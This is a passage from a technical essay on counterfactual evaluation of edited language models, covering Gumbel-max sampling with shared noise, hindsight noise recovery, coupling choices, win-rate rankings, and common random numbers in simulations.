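|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 35.7% | 4.6% | 59.7% |
| London | 0% | 58.8% | 41.2% |
| Rome | 0% | 0% | 100% |
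| *Anything, with fresh noise* | *25%* | *15%* | *60%* |

A text that already said Rome keeps it, and a text that said London never changes to Paris.

Chatzi and colleagues note that the guarantee can fail when the software discards unlikely tokens before drawing. Suppose the software keeps only the two most likely tokens. The original model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and draws B. An edit changes these to 0.30, 0.29 and 0.41. B is no longer in the top two, so the edited model may draw A, although A's probability fell by a larger factor than B's. Chatzi and colleagues also cite Haugh and Singal, who argue that whether stability is appropriate depends on the application, and that it sometimes permits counterfactuals it was designed to exclude.

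### Finding the cases worth reviewing

Oberst and Sontag developed this for medicine. In their setting, a computer has learned a new treatment policy from a hospital's records of patients treated by doctors. Before anyone uses the policy, they want to identify the patients whose outcomes it would have changed, so that a doctor can read their charts.

They show that pairs can break an average down in this way. Write τ for an observed episode, u for noise values consistent with it, and R for the reward (here +1 if the patient goes home and −1 if the patient dies). Then

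E[R under the new policy] − E[R under the old policy] = average over τ of the average over u of [R(τ_new(u)) − R(τ)]

where τ_new(u) is the episode that the new policy would have produced with noise u. The average difference is the same as before, but each observed patient now has a share of it.

They tried the method on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The simulator tracked heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose, but they hid glucose and diabetes from the algorithm that learned the new policy, so that the policy would be bad but look good. Over 100 repetitions, the old policy's average reward was 0.31 and the new policy's actual average was −0.27, but an estimate based on the learned model of the patients put the new policy's average at 0.81. Averaging over counterfactual episodes gave a similarly optimistic estimate.

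The individual pairs were more useful. About 10% of the patients had died but, according to the model, would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, and all five counterfactual episodes ended with the patient going home. The learned model didn't include glucose, so it predicted a discharge once the other three signs were normal and treatment stopped.

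So the counterfactuals helped reveal the mistake partly because they were wrong about the patients. The study is therefore good evidence that pairs help a reviewer decide where to look, but not that they show what would have happened. An evaluator comparing language models is better placed because the second output comes from the edited model itself, not a learned approximation.

### Recovering noise that nobody recorded

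The company in the opening example may have kept the model's text but not the noise that produced it. Ravfogel and colleagues deal with this by *hindsight sampling*, which draws noise values at random from those that would have made the original model write the text. The algorithm first works through the text one position at a time:

1. Run the original model on the text so far to get the logits ℓ.
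2. Sample the winning sum, meaning the logit plus noise of the token that actually appears. It follows a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ exp(ℓ).
3. Sample a sum for every other token, from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's own logit and cut off at the winning sum.
4. Subtract each token's logit from its sum. What remains is the noise.

It then generates the new text by adding the stored noise for each position to the edited model's logits and choosing the token with the largest sum. If the new text is longer than the old one, it draws fresh noise for the extra positions.

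In the second step, the distribution of the winning sum doesn't depend on which token won, which may seem suspicious. The poster session with eight students and two professors an hour shows why this is true. The wait for the first visitor depends on the total rate of ten visitors an hour, so learning afterwards that the visitor was a professor doesn't help estimate how long the wait was.

For a worked example, take a text in which the original model wrote that the Louvre is in Paris. The probabilities are 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 before the edit and 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60 after it. Using log-probabilities as the logits makes the shift in step 2 zero. Draw u = 0.60, so the winning sum is −log(−log 0.60) = 0.67. To sample a sum below a winning value T for a token with probability p, the program can draw v uniformly between 0 and 1 and compute

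−log(e^(−T) − (log v)/p)

With v = 0.50 for London and 0.80 for Rome, this gives −1.38 and −1.01.

| Token | log p, original | Sampled sum | Recovered noise | log p, edited | Sum, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | −0.36 | **0.67** | 1.03 | −1.39 | −0.36 |
| London | −1.61 | −1.38 | 0.23 | −1.90 | −1.67 |
| Rome | −2.30 | −1.01 | 1.29 | −0.51 | **0.78** |

The edited model draws Rome. But if u had been 0.90, with the same values of v, the noise for Paris would have been 2.61, and the edited model would have drawn Paris, by 1.22 to 0.94. Both answers are consistent with the observed text. Over many repetitions, the edited model would draw Paris 35.7% of the time, London 4.6% and Rome 59.7%, as in the first row of the stability table. Hindsight sampling therefore gives only the probabilities of what would have happened on the occasion in question, and each replay is one draw from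 them.

A simpler method, which Oberst and Sontag also mention, is to keep drawing complete sets of noise until one produces the observed token. For a token with probability 0.001, this takes about 1,000 attempts, so sampling the noise directly is much more practical.

*Deep Structural Causal Models for Tractable Counterfactual Inference* (2020) gives a formula for the winning token's noise that reduces to G − log p, where G is an ordinary Gumbel value and p is the token's probability. The algorithm therefore attributes more noise to a winning token that was less likely. A token with probability 0.01 gets an extra 4.6, so it will still win after the edit unless the probabilities change a great deal.

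Ravfogel and colleagues used the algorithm mainly to look for side effects on unrelated text, but they also applied it to 75 sentences in which GPT2-XL had placed the Louvre in Paris. Of the edited model's versions, 54.6% placed it in Rome and the rest kept it in Paris. An ordinary test of the edit could have produced a similar success rate, but the pairs also show which sentences the edit failed to change.

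### Replaying recorded noise

Chatzi and colleagues can skip the inference step because they store the generator's state. This takes little memory, since a state is a few integers, whereas the noise has one value for every token in the vocabulary. They change a word in the model's text, rather than the model itself, and ask how the text would have continued.

In one example, Llama 3 wrote a story about a Captain Lyra who finds a treasure island and ends up alone. The captain was then renamed Maeve, and the model wrote the rest again. With fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words. With the stored noise, it followed the original through the search for the island, but then Maeve was reunited with a lost love. Deleting the word "trusty" from a description of the ship instead changed only the last few words of the story.

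They then measured this on a larger scale. Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B each answered 2,000 questions taken from real chatbot conversations. In every answer they replaced a random word in the first half and, separately, one in the second half, which gave 4,000 altered texts per model. Each model continued these once with fresh noise and once with the stored noise. They compared the continuations with the original text by *edit distance*, the number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, adjusted for length. For both models and at every temperature they tried, the stored noise gave continuations closer to the original than fresh noise did. This was also true when they discarded unlikely tokens, although stability is then no longer guaranteed.

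For Llama 3, they repeated the test with the rule that lays the probabilities along a line, which lacks stability. Reusing the random numbers still brought the texts closer together than fresh noise did, but not as close as under Gumbel-max sampling, so stability adds to the effect. However, edit distance measures only how much a continuation resembles the original, and a close resemblance doesn't show that the continuation is the one that would have occurred.

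Chatzi and colleagues also tested for social bias. They had Llama 3 invent census records, including incomes, for 114 people, and the median income was exactly the same for men and women. They then changed each person's sex and replayed the noise. Most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. The equal medians had hidden this, but they are evidence only at the level of association. Changing everyone's sex and using fresh noise would also have revealed an average effect. The pairs add that the change made no difference at all for many individuals.

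### Tests with a known answer

Checking a counterfactual directly requires a case where the right answer is known. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) creates such cases with a simulated 5G phone network. An operator asks for a certain setup in plain language, Llama 3 turns the request into settings for a base station, the network runs, and the model writes a report. The operator wants to know what the report would have said if the request had been different, for example with more users or another way of sharing capacity.

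Here the noise comes from two places. The language model's noise is available, so Farzaneh and colleagues replay it. The network's randomness, such as changes in signal strength and traffic, is hidden, so they use a simplified simulator of the network to train a neural network to infer this randomness from the observed performance. A detailed emulator stands in for the real network, and they get the right answer by rerunning it with the new request and the same random seed.

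They compared three ways of predicting the right answer on 100 test cases. The second column below shows their method, the third a fresh run of the detailed emulator, and the last a fresh run of the simplified simulator.

| | Replayed and inferred noise | Fresh run, detailed emulator | Fresh run, simplified simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data rate, mean absolute error | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Delay, mean absolute error | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
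| Data rate, peak correlation with the right answer | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Delay, peak correlation with the right answer | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

GPT-4 also judged which of the three written reports best matched the correct one, and chose the method with replayed noise in 92 of the 100 cases. The detailed emulator did worse even though it used the "real" system, so knowing what happened the first time helped more than having the exact network to experiment on.

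The inferred noise is uncertain, so the method can also produce several candidate reports. Farzaneh and colleagues use 150 cases with known answers to set the rules for accepting candidates and for when to stop producing them. The set then contains at least one report close enough to the right one, with a probability the user chooses.

These results are good evidence that hidden noise can be recovered, but they can't establish the counterfactual view. Farzaneh and colleagues define the right answer as a rerun with the same seed, so predicting that rerun accurately doesn't show that it is what would have happened. The study also changes the request rather than the model, so it doesn't test how well replay works after a weight edit.

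### Texts that no model wrote

The meaning of the noise is less obvious when a person wrote the text. *Gumbel Machine*, the method for rewriting student work, treats each piece as if a language model had written it and uses hindsight sampling to recover the noise the model would have needed to produce it. For the rewrite, it multiplies this noise by a number β that controls how strongly the noise pulls the new text towards the old one. The main experiments set β to 0.1 for summaries and 0.05 for essays. Multiplying the noise by β has the same effect on a draw as multiplying the temperature by β, so the rewrite isn't strictly a counterfactual for the model at its normal temperature.

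Replaying the noise preserved more of the student's text. Similarity here is one minus the edit distance, and validity is how well the rewrites' scores agree with the requested scores. For the summaries, adding the noise to a model already trained for the task raised similarity from 0.32 to 0.39 and lowered validity from 0.69 to 0.67. For the essays, similarity rose from 0.22 to 0.48, but validity fell from 0.61 to 0.40. Four teachers compared the *Gumbel Machine* rewrites of the summaries with rewrites from a model told to make minimal edits. When they saw a difference in similarity, they found the *Gumbel Machine* version closer to the original 62% of the time, but overall they rated the two about equally useful.

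*Gumbel Machine* describes its results as counterfactuals under a stand-in model, not as what the student would have written. Students plan and revise, while the model writes from left to right. Before training on student work, the model also assigned low probability to much of it, so the recovered noise mostly reflected the gap between the model and the students. This fits the formula for the winning token's noise, which grows as the token's probability falls.

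*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) raises an objection that also applies to texts a model did write. Replaying the noise always makes the observed token more likely, even when the token means something different in the new context. In the paper's example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In another scene the agent meets a lion, and option 2 is to face it. Replay favours option 2 again, so the agent that was cautious with the bear becomes reckless with the lion.

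When an evaluator changes only the weights, both models sample from the same list of options, so this can't happen on the first token. It can happen later, once the two texts have diverged and the noise for a position applies to a different sentence in each. Pona and colleagues report one such case, in which a model steered to change a person's gender wrote a short biography that no longer fitted the profession in the original.

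Their alternative carries over the meaning of the choice, such as cautious or brave, but not the token's noise. In tests on a text game, biographies and online comments, this kept the meaning more consistent than token-level replay did. By design, though, it leaves out how the program picks its tokens. It may well give a better answer to what a similarly cautious agent would do, which is a different question from what this program would have printed.

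### The evaluator wrote the sampler

The usual objection to counterfactuals about individuals is that nobody knows the mechanism, and different mechanisms can fit the same data but imply different counterfactuals. Oberst and Sontag accept that no data could show that patients' bodies follow the Gumbel-max rule. They describe the rule as an assumption that may be realistic in some settings.

A language model's sampling mechanism is a few lines of code. If that code draws tokens by adding Gumbel noise to the logits, the Gumbel-max model describes the program and doesn't have to be assumed. The evaluator can store the noise, swap the weights and run the same code again. The question of what the program would have printed with the other weights then has a definite answer, as it would for any deterministic program given a different input. This is the main argument for the counterfactual view,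 and it seems hard to dispute for recorded noise, as long as the program really gives both models the same noise.

Ravfogel and colleagues rely on a weaker argument because they want to cover texts from models whose sampling code they haven't seen. They appeal to a 1927 theory by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, in which people add random noise to the value of each option and choose the highest total. If a model chooses among three or more tokens this way, with independent noise from one common distribution, and its probabilities follow the softmax formula, then the noise must follow the Gumbel distribution. This rules out other distributions only if one already accepts Thurstone's account. Ravfogel and colleagues call their argument "an appeal to precedent" and say that other choices are possible.

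How much a pair shows therefore depends on where the first text came from. If the noise was recorded and the sampler is known, the second text is what the program would have printed with the edited model. If the sampler is known but the noise was not recorded, hindsight sampling gives the correct probabilities. A company that buys access to a model online may know neither the noise nor the sampler, and would have to guess the sampling rule. If the first text is a student's essay, there is no sampling rule.

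The evaluator writes the sampler and could have written a different one. In *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, Lorberbom, Johnson and colleagues (2021) recommend choosing the sampling mechanism by a measurable criterion, such as how precisely it estimates a treatment's effect, and train mechanisms that do better than Gumbel-max by that criterion. An evaluator who follows their advice changes the counterfactual output for a given text without changing either model's probabilities.

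## The view that only output distributions matter

An evaluator can change which outputs are paired by changing the sampling rule, without changing how either model behaves. On the distributional view, the pairs therefore reflect the sampler as much as the models, and an evaluator should judge an edit's effects only by how often each model produces each kind of output.

The best argument for this view is that a user's chance of getting a wrong or dangerous answer depends only on the edited model's probabilities for that request. Once a company has installed the edited model, the user gets one output per request and never sees what the original would have written with the same noise. If the company also replaced its sampling software with another program that draws tokens with the same probabilities, users could not detect the change from any number of requests, but every pair the evaluator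 has collected could come out differently if generated again from the same seeds.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) already work this way in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, where they look for the causes of odd model behaviour by editing prompts and comparing how often the behaviour occurs. For example, the model Gemma misstated the range of a function called randomNum in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They call these counterfactual experiments, although in Pearl's terms they are interventions. An effect this large can be detected without pairing answers by seed. With 30 answers on each side, however, the standard error of a difference can reach 13 percentage points, so the method would miss a side effect of a few points unless the evaluator sampled far more answers.

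### One change, several counterfactuals

The example with four outcomes from Oberst and Sontag shows how much depends on the sampling rule. The probabilities of 0.25, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20 become 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, and the program uses the rule that lays them along a line. It can lay out the outcomes in any order. Here are the stretches of the line for two orders:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
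|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1, 2, 3, 4, before | 0–0.25 | **0.25–0.50** | 0.50–0.80 | 0.80–1 |
| Order 1, 2, 3, 4, after | none | 0–0.25 | **0.25–0.50** | 0.50–1 |
| Order 1, 2, 4, 3, before | 0–0.25 | **0.25–0.50** | 0.70–1 | 0.50–0.70 |
| Order 1, 2, 4, 3, after | none | 0–0.25 | 0.75–1 | **0.25–0.75** |

Suppose outcome 2 occurred, so the random number is between 0.25 and 0.50 with either order. After the intervention, the same number produces outcome 3 if the program lists outcome 3 before outcome 4, and outcome 4 if it lists outcome 4 first. Both versions of the program produce every outcome with the right probability before and after the intervention, so, as Oberst and Sontag point out, no one could use data to distinguish them.

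Other rules can give different results. For example, if the outcomes are ordered 2, 3, 4, 1, outcome 2 occupies the interval from 0 to 0.25 both before and after the edit, so samples of outcome 2 never change.

| Sampling rule | If outcome 2 occurred before, the result after is | Outputs that stay the same overall |
|---|---|---|
| Line, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | always 3 | 20% |
| Line, order 1, 2, 4, 3 | always 4 | 45% |
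| Line, order 2, 3, 4, 1 | always 2 | 70% |
| Gumbel-max | 2 in 77% of cases, 4 in 23% | 60% |
| Independent noise | 2 in 25%, 3 in 25%, 4 in 50% | 24% |

One evaluator could report that this intervention changed 80% of outputs and another that it changed 30%, and both would have calculated correctly.

Counterfactual stability rules out the order 1, 2, 3, 4 but doesn't settle the choice among the rest. For these probabilities, the other two orders and Gumbel-max all satisfy it, yet one of the two orders always turns outcome 2 into outcome 4 and the other always keeps it. When there are more than two outcomes, Oberst and Sontag know of no rule besides Gumbel-max that is stable for every pair of distributions, and they leave open whether one exists.

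### How often an edit turns a right answer wrong

Evaluators often want to know how many right answers an edit spoiled. Let p0 be the original model's chance of being right and p1 the edited model's. The share of draws that go from right to wrong can't be larger than the original's share of right answers or the edited model's share of wrong ones. If accuracy fell, the share must at least cover the fall. It therefore lies between

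max(0, p0 − p1) and min(p0, 1 − p1)

and some coupling reaches each end. Suppose both models are right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question. Under stable shared noise, the edit spoils no answers. Under independent noise it spoils 0.9 × 0.1, or 9%, and under the least favourable coupling it spoils 10%, because every mistake by the edited model falls on a draw that the original got right.

The same limits apply when the subjects are people. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, considers an online experiment in which half of the users shown the old version of a page click, and so do half of those shown the new one. These results would appear if the change affected nobody, or if it made half the users click and stopped the other half from clicking. Kallus proves that data can determine the share harmed only in degenerate cases, where at least one version always has the same result for people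 with the same observed characteristics.

*Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that each event counted in the share harmed compares the same individual's outcomes with and without treatment, even though the share looks like an ordinary population statistic. A trial measures how common each outcome is in each group, but it can't show which treated and untreated outcomes belong to the same individual.

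Kallus also shows how to narrow the range by computing the limits separately for each group of similar people and then averaging them. For a language model, the natural group is a prompt. Unlike someone running a trial, an evaluator can run both models on the same prompt as often as they like. Suppose an edit lowers accuracy from 0.95 to 0.85 on half the prompts and raises it from 0.85 to 0.95 on the rest. Both models are right 90% of the time overall, and that figure alone allows between 0% and 10% of answers to have gone from right to wrong. The limits per prompt are 10% and 15% on the first half and 0% and 5% on the second, so the overall range is 5% to 10%. The evaluator can therefore establish, without using shared seeds, that the edit turned at least 5% of answers from right to wrong under any coupling.

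With two possible answers, stable shared noise spoils only as many answers as the lower limit requires. The evaluator's count of spoiled answers then estimates the average loss per prompt, which depends only on the models. This no longer holds with more than two possible answers. If both models are right 90% of the time, but the original's mistakes are all B and the edited model's are all C, Gumbel-max sampling turns 8.2% of answers from right to wrong, compared with 9% under independent noise. A supporter of the distributional view would say that the edit replaced one mistake with another and spoiled nothing, because a different coupling keeps every right answer right.

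### Which measures depend on the coupling

To test whether a measure depends on the coupling, an evaluator can shuffle the edited model's outputs within each prompt and recompute the measure. If the expected result can change, the measure depends on how the outputs were paired. The table gives several measures for the yes-or-no question above, where "yes" is correct and both models answer "yes" 90% of the time.

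| Measure | Stable shared noise | Independent noise | Most opposed noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited model's accuracy | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Difference in accuracy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flip rate (pairs whose outputs differ) | 0% | 18% | 20% |
| Outputs harmed (right turned wrong) | 0% | 9% | 10% |
| Edited model's win-rate | 0% | 9% | 10% |
| Average edit distance, in characters | 0 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

Only the quantities in the first two rows don't depend on the coupling. A refusal rate, an average length, and the difference between two such averages don't depend on it either. The average change among the worst-affected outputs does, as Kallus notes for the worst-affected people. McNemar's test uses both kinds of quantity, since the number of discordant pairs depends on the coupling but the expected difference between losses and gains doesn't.

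An evaluator who always uses independent noise can calculate a definite value for every row from the two distributions. However, these values are awkward measures of change, because 18% of the outputs differ even though the two models in the table are identical on this question.

### Win-rates and rankings

The dependence matters in practice when a judge compares two models' answers and the evaluator counts how often each model wins. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with three models and two prompts. Each prompt has one good answer and one bad one, and two models tie when they give the same answer. A model's win-rate is the average over both prompts and both opponents.

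| | Chance of good answer, prompt 1 | Chance of good answer, prompt 2 | Mean success | Win-rate, independent noise | Win-rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| Model 2 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.690 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
| Model 3 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.695 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 |

The models rank 3, 2, 1 under independent noise and 1, 3, 2 under shared noise, and collecting more samples wouldn't remove the disagreement. Most wins under independent noise are due to luck. On the first prompt, model 1 is weaker than model 2 but still beats it in 0.40 × 0.52, or 20.8%, of comparisons under independent noise, and in none under shared noise.

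Mean success also ranks the models 1, 3, 2, in agreement with shared noise, but in other examples it can agree with independent noise instead. Suppose model 1 always succeeds on one prompt and always fails on the other, while model 2 succeeds 60% of the time on both and model 3 succeeds 55% of the time on both. Model 1 has the lowest mean success, 0.50, but shared noise gives it the highest win-rate, 0.21 against 0.18 and 0.14. Independent noise gives 0.21, 0.29 and 0.25, the same order as mean success. Under shared noise, winning by a wide margin on some prompts raises a model's win-rate, and the win-rate doesn't count its equally wide losses on others.

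Subtracting losses from wins removes the discrepancy. In the example from Corvelo Benz and colleagues, the three models then score +0.0075, −0.0075 and 0 under both kinds of noise, which ranks them in the same order as mean success does. This works because each answer is either good or bad, so wins minus losses equals the difference in mean success.

This view fails when answers have more than two levels of quality. For example, two identical models might each write poor, fair and good answers equally often. A coupling could match the first model's good answers with the second's fair ones, fair with poor, and poor with good. The first model would then win two thirds of the comparisons against its own copy. Nobody would choose this coupling, but it leaves both models' output distributions unchanged.

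Corvelo Benz and colleagues also had their six Llama models answer 500 questions from a public chatbot platform with ten seeds each, and GPT-4o chose the better answer in each pair or declared a tie. Win-rates were generally lower under shared noise, probably in part because ties became more common. For the 8-bit version of the 8B model, ties rose by 24% against the uncompressed model and by 11% and 15% against the two 4-bit versions. With independent noise, the uncompressed model and its 8-bit version shared first place because their average win-rates, 38.6% and 38.3%, were too close to separate. With shared noise, their win-rates were 36.7% and 35.6%, and the uncompressed model alone ranked first.

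Corvelo Benz and colleagues conclude that a model's apparent advantage under the usual method may come from the randomness of generation. Their experiment can't establish this, because it has no separate measure of quality to show which ranking is right. A given model's win-rate under independent noise is the chance that a person who sees one fresh answer from each model prefers that model's answer. Visitors to a site that shows two anonymous answers side by side are in this position, so it's hard to call that win-rate mistaken. Shared noise seems more useful for finding out whether compression damaged a model, since it turns many chance wins between near-identical models into ties.

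### Maximal and learned couplings

If many couplings fit the same two models, an evaluator could choose one on principle. One candidate is the *maximal coupling*, which makes the outputs agree as often as the two distributions allow. The best possible rate of agreement is 1 − D, where D is the *total variation distance*:

D = ½ Σ_i |p_i − q_i|

In the example with four outcomes, D is 0.30, so at most 70% of outputs can stay the same. *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding* (Daliri, Musco and Suresh, 2024) describes the standard procedure for reaching this maximum. The procedure draws token i from the original model and keeps it for the edited model with probability min(1, q_i/p_i). Otherwise, it draws a replacement from the tokens whose probability rose, in proportion to the rise.

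The procedure needs both models' probabilities to draw the edited model's token. No company would run its edited model that way, so the result can't be what the edited model would have produced. Daliri and colleagues run into the same problem in speculative decoding, where a small model drafts tokens for a large one to accept or replace. With the maximal coupling, replacing the small model changes the text the large model writes from a given seed. Gumbel-max sampling with shared noise avoids this because each model's token depends only on the noise and that model's own probabilities.

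Lorberbom and colleagues prove that no fixed rule of this kind can achieve the maximum agreement for every pair of distributions, even with only three outcomes. Daliri and colleagues show that Gumbel-max sampling nevertheless makes two tokens agree with probability at least (1 − D)/(1 + D). Its flip rate for a single token is therefore between D and 2D/(1 + D). If an edit moves 1% of the probability, between 1% and 2% of tokens change. The single-token flip rate under Gumbel-max does therefore give information about the distributions, because it determines D to within a factor of two. But an evaluator who can read the probabilities could report D directly, without a coupling.

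Lorberbom and colleagues respond to the impossibility result by training the rule. They start from a family of rules that all draw each outcome with the right probability but pair outcomes differently. The user specifies a loss, such as the squared difference between the two scores, and a set of comparisons to train on. The learned rules remained more precise than Gumbel-max on comparisons outside the training set.

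Minimising the variance has no downside for someone estimating an average, but it is harder to accept as an account of individual outputs. Lorberbom and colleagues suggest that it amounts to assuming that a treatment's effect is spread as evenly as possible over the noise. Nothing about a model and its edited version makes an even spread more likely.

### Couplings for ordered outcomes

Another approach is to choose the sampling method based on the kind of outcome. Sinnott, Karimi and Kohandel (2026), in *TACC*, discuss a bank that places a loan applicant in a risk tier and then offers a loan product. They use Gumbel-max for the products, which have no natural order. Because the tiers are ordered, they sample them with one shared noise value and a set of ordered thresholds, so an applicant whose finances improve never drops to a worse tier.

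The choice of coupling matters when edited language models give ratings. Suppose a model rates an essay 1 or 2 with equal probability, and after an edit rates it 2 or 3 with equal probability. Under the ordered coupling, every rating rises by one point. Under the maximal coupling, half the ratings stay at 2 and the other half jump from 1 to 3. Under Gumbel-max, which treats the three ratings as unrelated tokens, a third stay the same, a third rise by one point and a third rise by two. The average rise is one point under all three couplings, but an evaluator who asks whether the edit caused a few large changes or many small ones gets a different answer from each.

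Sinnott and colleagues used simulated systems with known mechanisms to test what happens when a researcher chooses the wrong coupling. The wrong coupling made errors in the counterfactuals three to nine times as large, even when the fitted model matched the data equally well, and more data did not reduce them. The researcher has to supply the order and can't detect a mistake in it from the fit. The results are strong evidence that the choice of coupling matters, but choosing by type worked best partly because the simulated systems had mechanisms suited to each type. When an evaluator works with a real language model, the sampler doesn't use the order at all.

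### Conclusions that hold under every mechanism

An evaluator can also compute a range for a counterfactual probability instead of choosing one distribution over the noise. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) do this in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, for systems that move from state to state as an agent acts. They treat each noise value as a list of what would happen next for every state and action. Many probability distributions over these lists match the same known transition probabilities, so they compute the lowest and highest values that the counterfactual probability takes across all of them.

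The range is often too wide to be useful. In the example with four outcomes, once outcome 2 has occurred, the counterfactual probability of each of outcomes 2, 3 and 4 can be anything from 0 to 1, and such ranges compound over many steps. Lally and colleagues therefore add two assumptions. The first is counterfactual stability. Under the second, counterfactual monotonicity, an observed outcome can't become less likely in the counterfactual, and an outcome that could have occurred but didn't can't become more likely. In the example, these assumptions rule out outcome 3 and cap outcome 4 at its ordinary probability of 50%, so the outcome stays 2 in 50% to 100% of cases. Gumbel-max gives 77%, but the assumptions alone don't justify such a precise figure.

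Lally and colleagues use the ranges to look for the fewest changes to an agent's actions that would have produced a better outcome under every remaining mechanism. For example, they would report that a different drug dose would have saved a patient only if this were true throughout the range. Someone evaluating an edited model could apply the same standard to claims about individual outputs, though many interesting claims would probably fail it.

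### Fixed and redrawn noise in one study

Wu and Xiao (2026) include both kinds of measure in *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight*. They asked language models which of two simulated patients to treat first. They then replaced some of one patient's details with the values that patient would have had as a member of another group, and recorded how much the models' choices changed. In their study, the noise produced the patient records rather than the tokens.

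In the main experiments, Wu and Xiao kept each patient's own random numbers when they generated the new details. As a check, they redrew these numbers five times for each patient, using each redraw for both groups' versions of the patient. The check therefore tested whether the original numbers mattered, not whether pairing did. Across two conditions with 99 pairs of patients, the effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.7 percentage points smaller with the original numbers, with a 95% interval from 7.4 points smaller to 4.3 points larger. For a version of DeepSeek, the differences were 0.1 and 0.6 points in opposite directions. These results are consistent with the expectation that an average shouldn't depend on the coupling, but the interval for Sonnet is too wide to exclude a difference of several points.

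A second test, on real hospital records, reordered categories much as Oberst and Sontag's example did. To change a patient's insurer and source of admission, Wu and Xiao laid the categories along a line and read off the other group's category at the patient's position. They tried three orders on the same 300 pairs of patients. The replacement changed 89 patients' records with the original order, 112 with the order reversed and 94 with a random order. The average effects on the model's choices were −0.33, −0.67 and +0.33 points, none distinguishable from zero. Reordering the categories therefore changed the number of altered records by up to about a quarter but did not change the conclusion about the average effect.

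### What a known sampler settles

Supporters of the counterfactual view can reply that a language model's sampler is known. Corvelo Benz and colleagues point out that the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, implements Gumbel-max. If that code produced the original output and the evaluator kept the noise, only one row in the table of sampling rules applies, because the other rows describe programs that nobody ran.

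This reply is right that the pair then records a fact about a particular program, which remains true even though other samplers exist. Someone who cares only about distributions can accept that and still ask what use the fact is. If the company switches to software that lays tokens along a line, the flip rate for the same edit may double, even though each user's chances of getting any given answer stay the same. A report that the edit "changed 40% of outputs" is therefore meaningful only if it names the sampler.

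Some questions depend on the program itself, as when a company asks whether an edit would have prevented a failure in its logs. If the model either complies or refuses in a single draw, Gumbel-max and the line rule, with the two options in a fixed order, give the same coupling, so the choice between these common samplers doesn't matter. With more than two outcomes the couplings can differ, and the company has to use its actual sampler.

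A decision to release the edited model is different, because it concerns future requests and future random draws. The company needs to know, for each prompt, how often the edited model will comply if the request is dangerous and how often it will fail if the request is ordinary. The two models' output distributions are enough to determine these rates.

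## Whether the same seed gives the same noise

Everything so far assumes that both models receive the same noise. A shared seed guarantees only that the two programs start from the same list of random numbers. The programs may use those numbers for different purposes, or round their calculations differently, so that the same number selects a different token. The outputs can then differ for reasons unrelated to the intervention.

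### A vaccine that does nothing

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, use a simulated epidemic to explain the first problem. A researcher simulates the same population with and without a vaccine, using the same seed. For each vaccinated person, the program draws an extra random number to decide whether the vaccine works. If the vaccine's efficacy is zero, it protects nobody, but the program still draws the extra numbers, so every later event gets a number that went to a different event in the run without the vaccine.

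In an invented example, each of three people catches a disease if their random number is below 0.30. Anyone who catches it needs another random number to set the incubation period. Only person 1 gets the vaccine.

| Random number | Use without the vaccine | Use with the zero-efficacy vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | Person 1 catches it | Person 1 would catch it |
| 0.55 | Person 1's incubation period | Vaccine check for person 1, which fails |
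| 0.81 | Person 2 escapes | Person 1's incubation period |
| 0.20 | Person 3 catches it | Person 2 catches it |
| 0.67 | Person 3's incubation period | Person 2's incubation period |
| 0.40 | Unused | Person 3 escapes |

Each run has two cases, but someone comparing the runs person by person would conclude that vaccinating person 1 infected person 2 and saved person 3.

A vaccine that works causes the same trouble even if the program needs no extra number to check it. When person 1 escapes infection, the program never draws an incubation period, and person 2 gets the second number on the list instead of the third. Buffalo and colleagues write this as

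I₂ = 1 if R_K < p₂, and 0 otherwise, where K = 2 + I₁

Here I₁ and I₂ indicate whether persons 1 and 2 catch the disease, p₂ is person 2's risk, and R_K is the K-th number on the list. Whether person 1 is infected now affects, through K, whether person 2 is infected, although the two never meet in the epidemic the researcher meant to simulate. Buffalo and colleagues warn that the covariance between the runs can even become negative.

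### Tying each number to an event

Their remedy is to make each random number depend on what it decides. They call a program *execution-invariant* if every event that occurs in both runs gets the same noise in both, whatever happened earlier. This holds if

U_e = g(seed, event e)

where g is a fixed function that scrambles its inputs into something that behaves like a random number. Noise of this kind is *event-keyed*. In the example, the program would ask for the number belonging to "infection, person 2" and get the same one with or without the vaccine. If person 1 never falls ill, the number for "incubation, person 1" simply goes unused. Suitable functions already exist, because programmers need them for parallel computing. Of two that Buffalo and colleagues mention, one takes about twice as long as a common ordinary generator and the other is slightly faster.

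If the key for a daily infection risk leaves out the date, each person gets the same random number every day. If the key includes something the vaccine changes, such as the number of cases that day, the noise will again differ between runs. People born during the simulation also need identifiers that match across runs. Numbering them in order of birth fails as soon as one run has an extra baby. Buffalo and colleagues suggest building each child's identifier from the parent's identifier and the child's place among its siblings.

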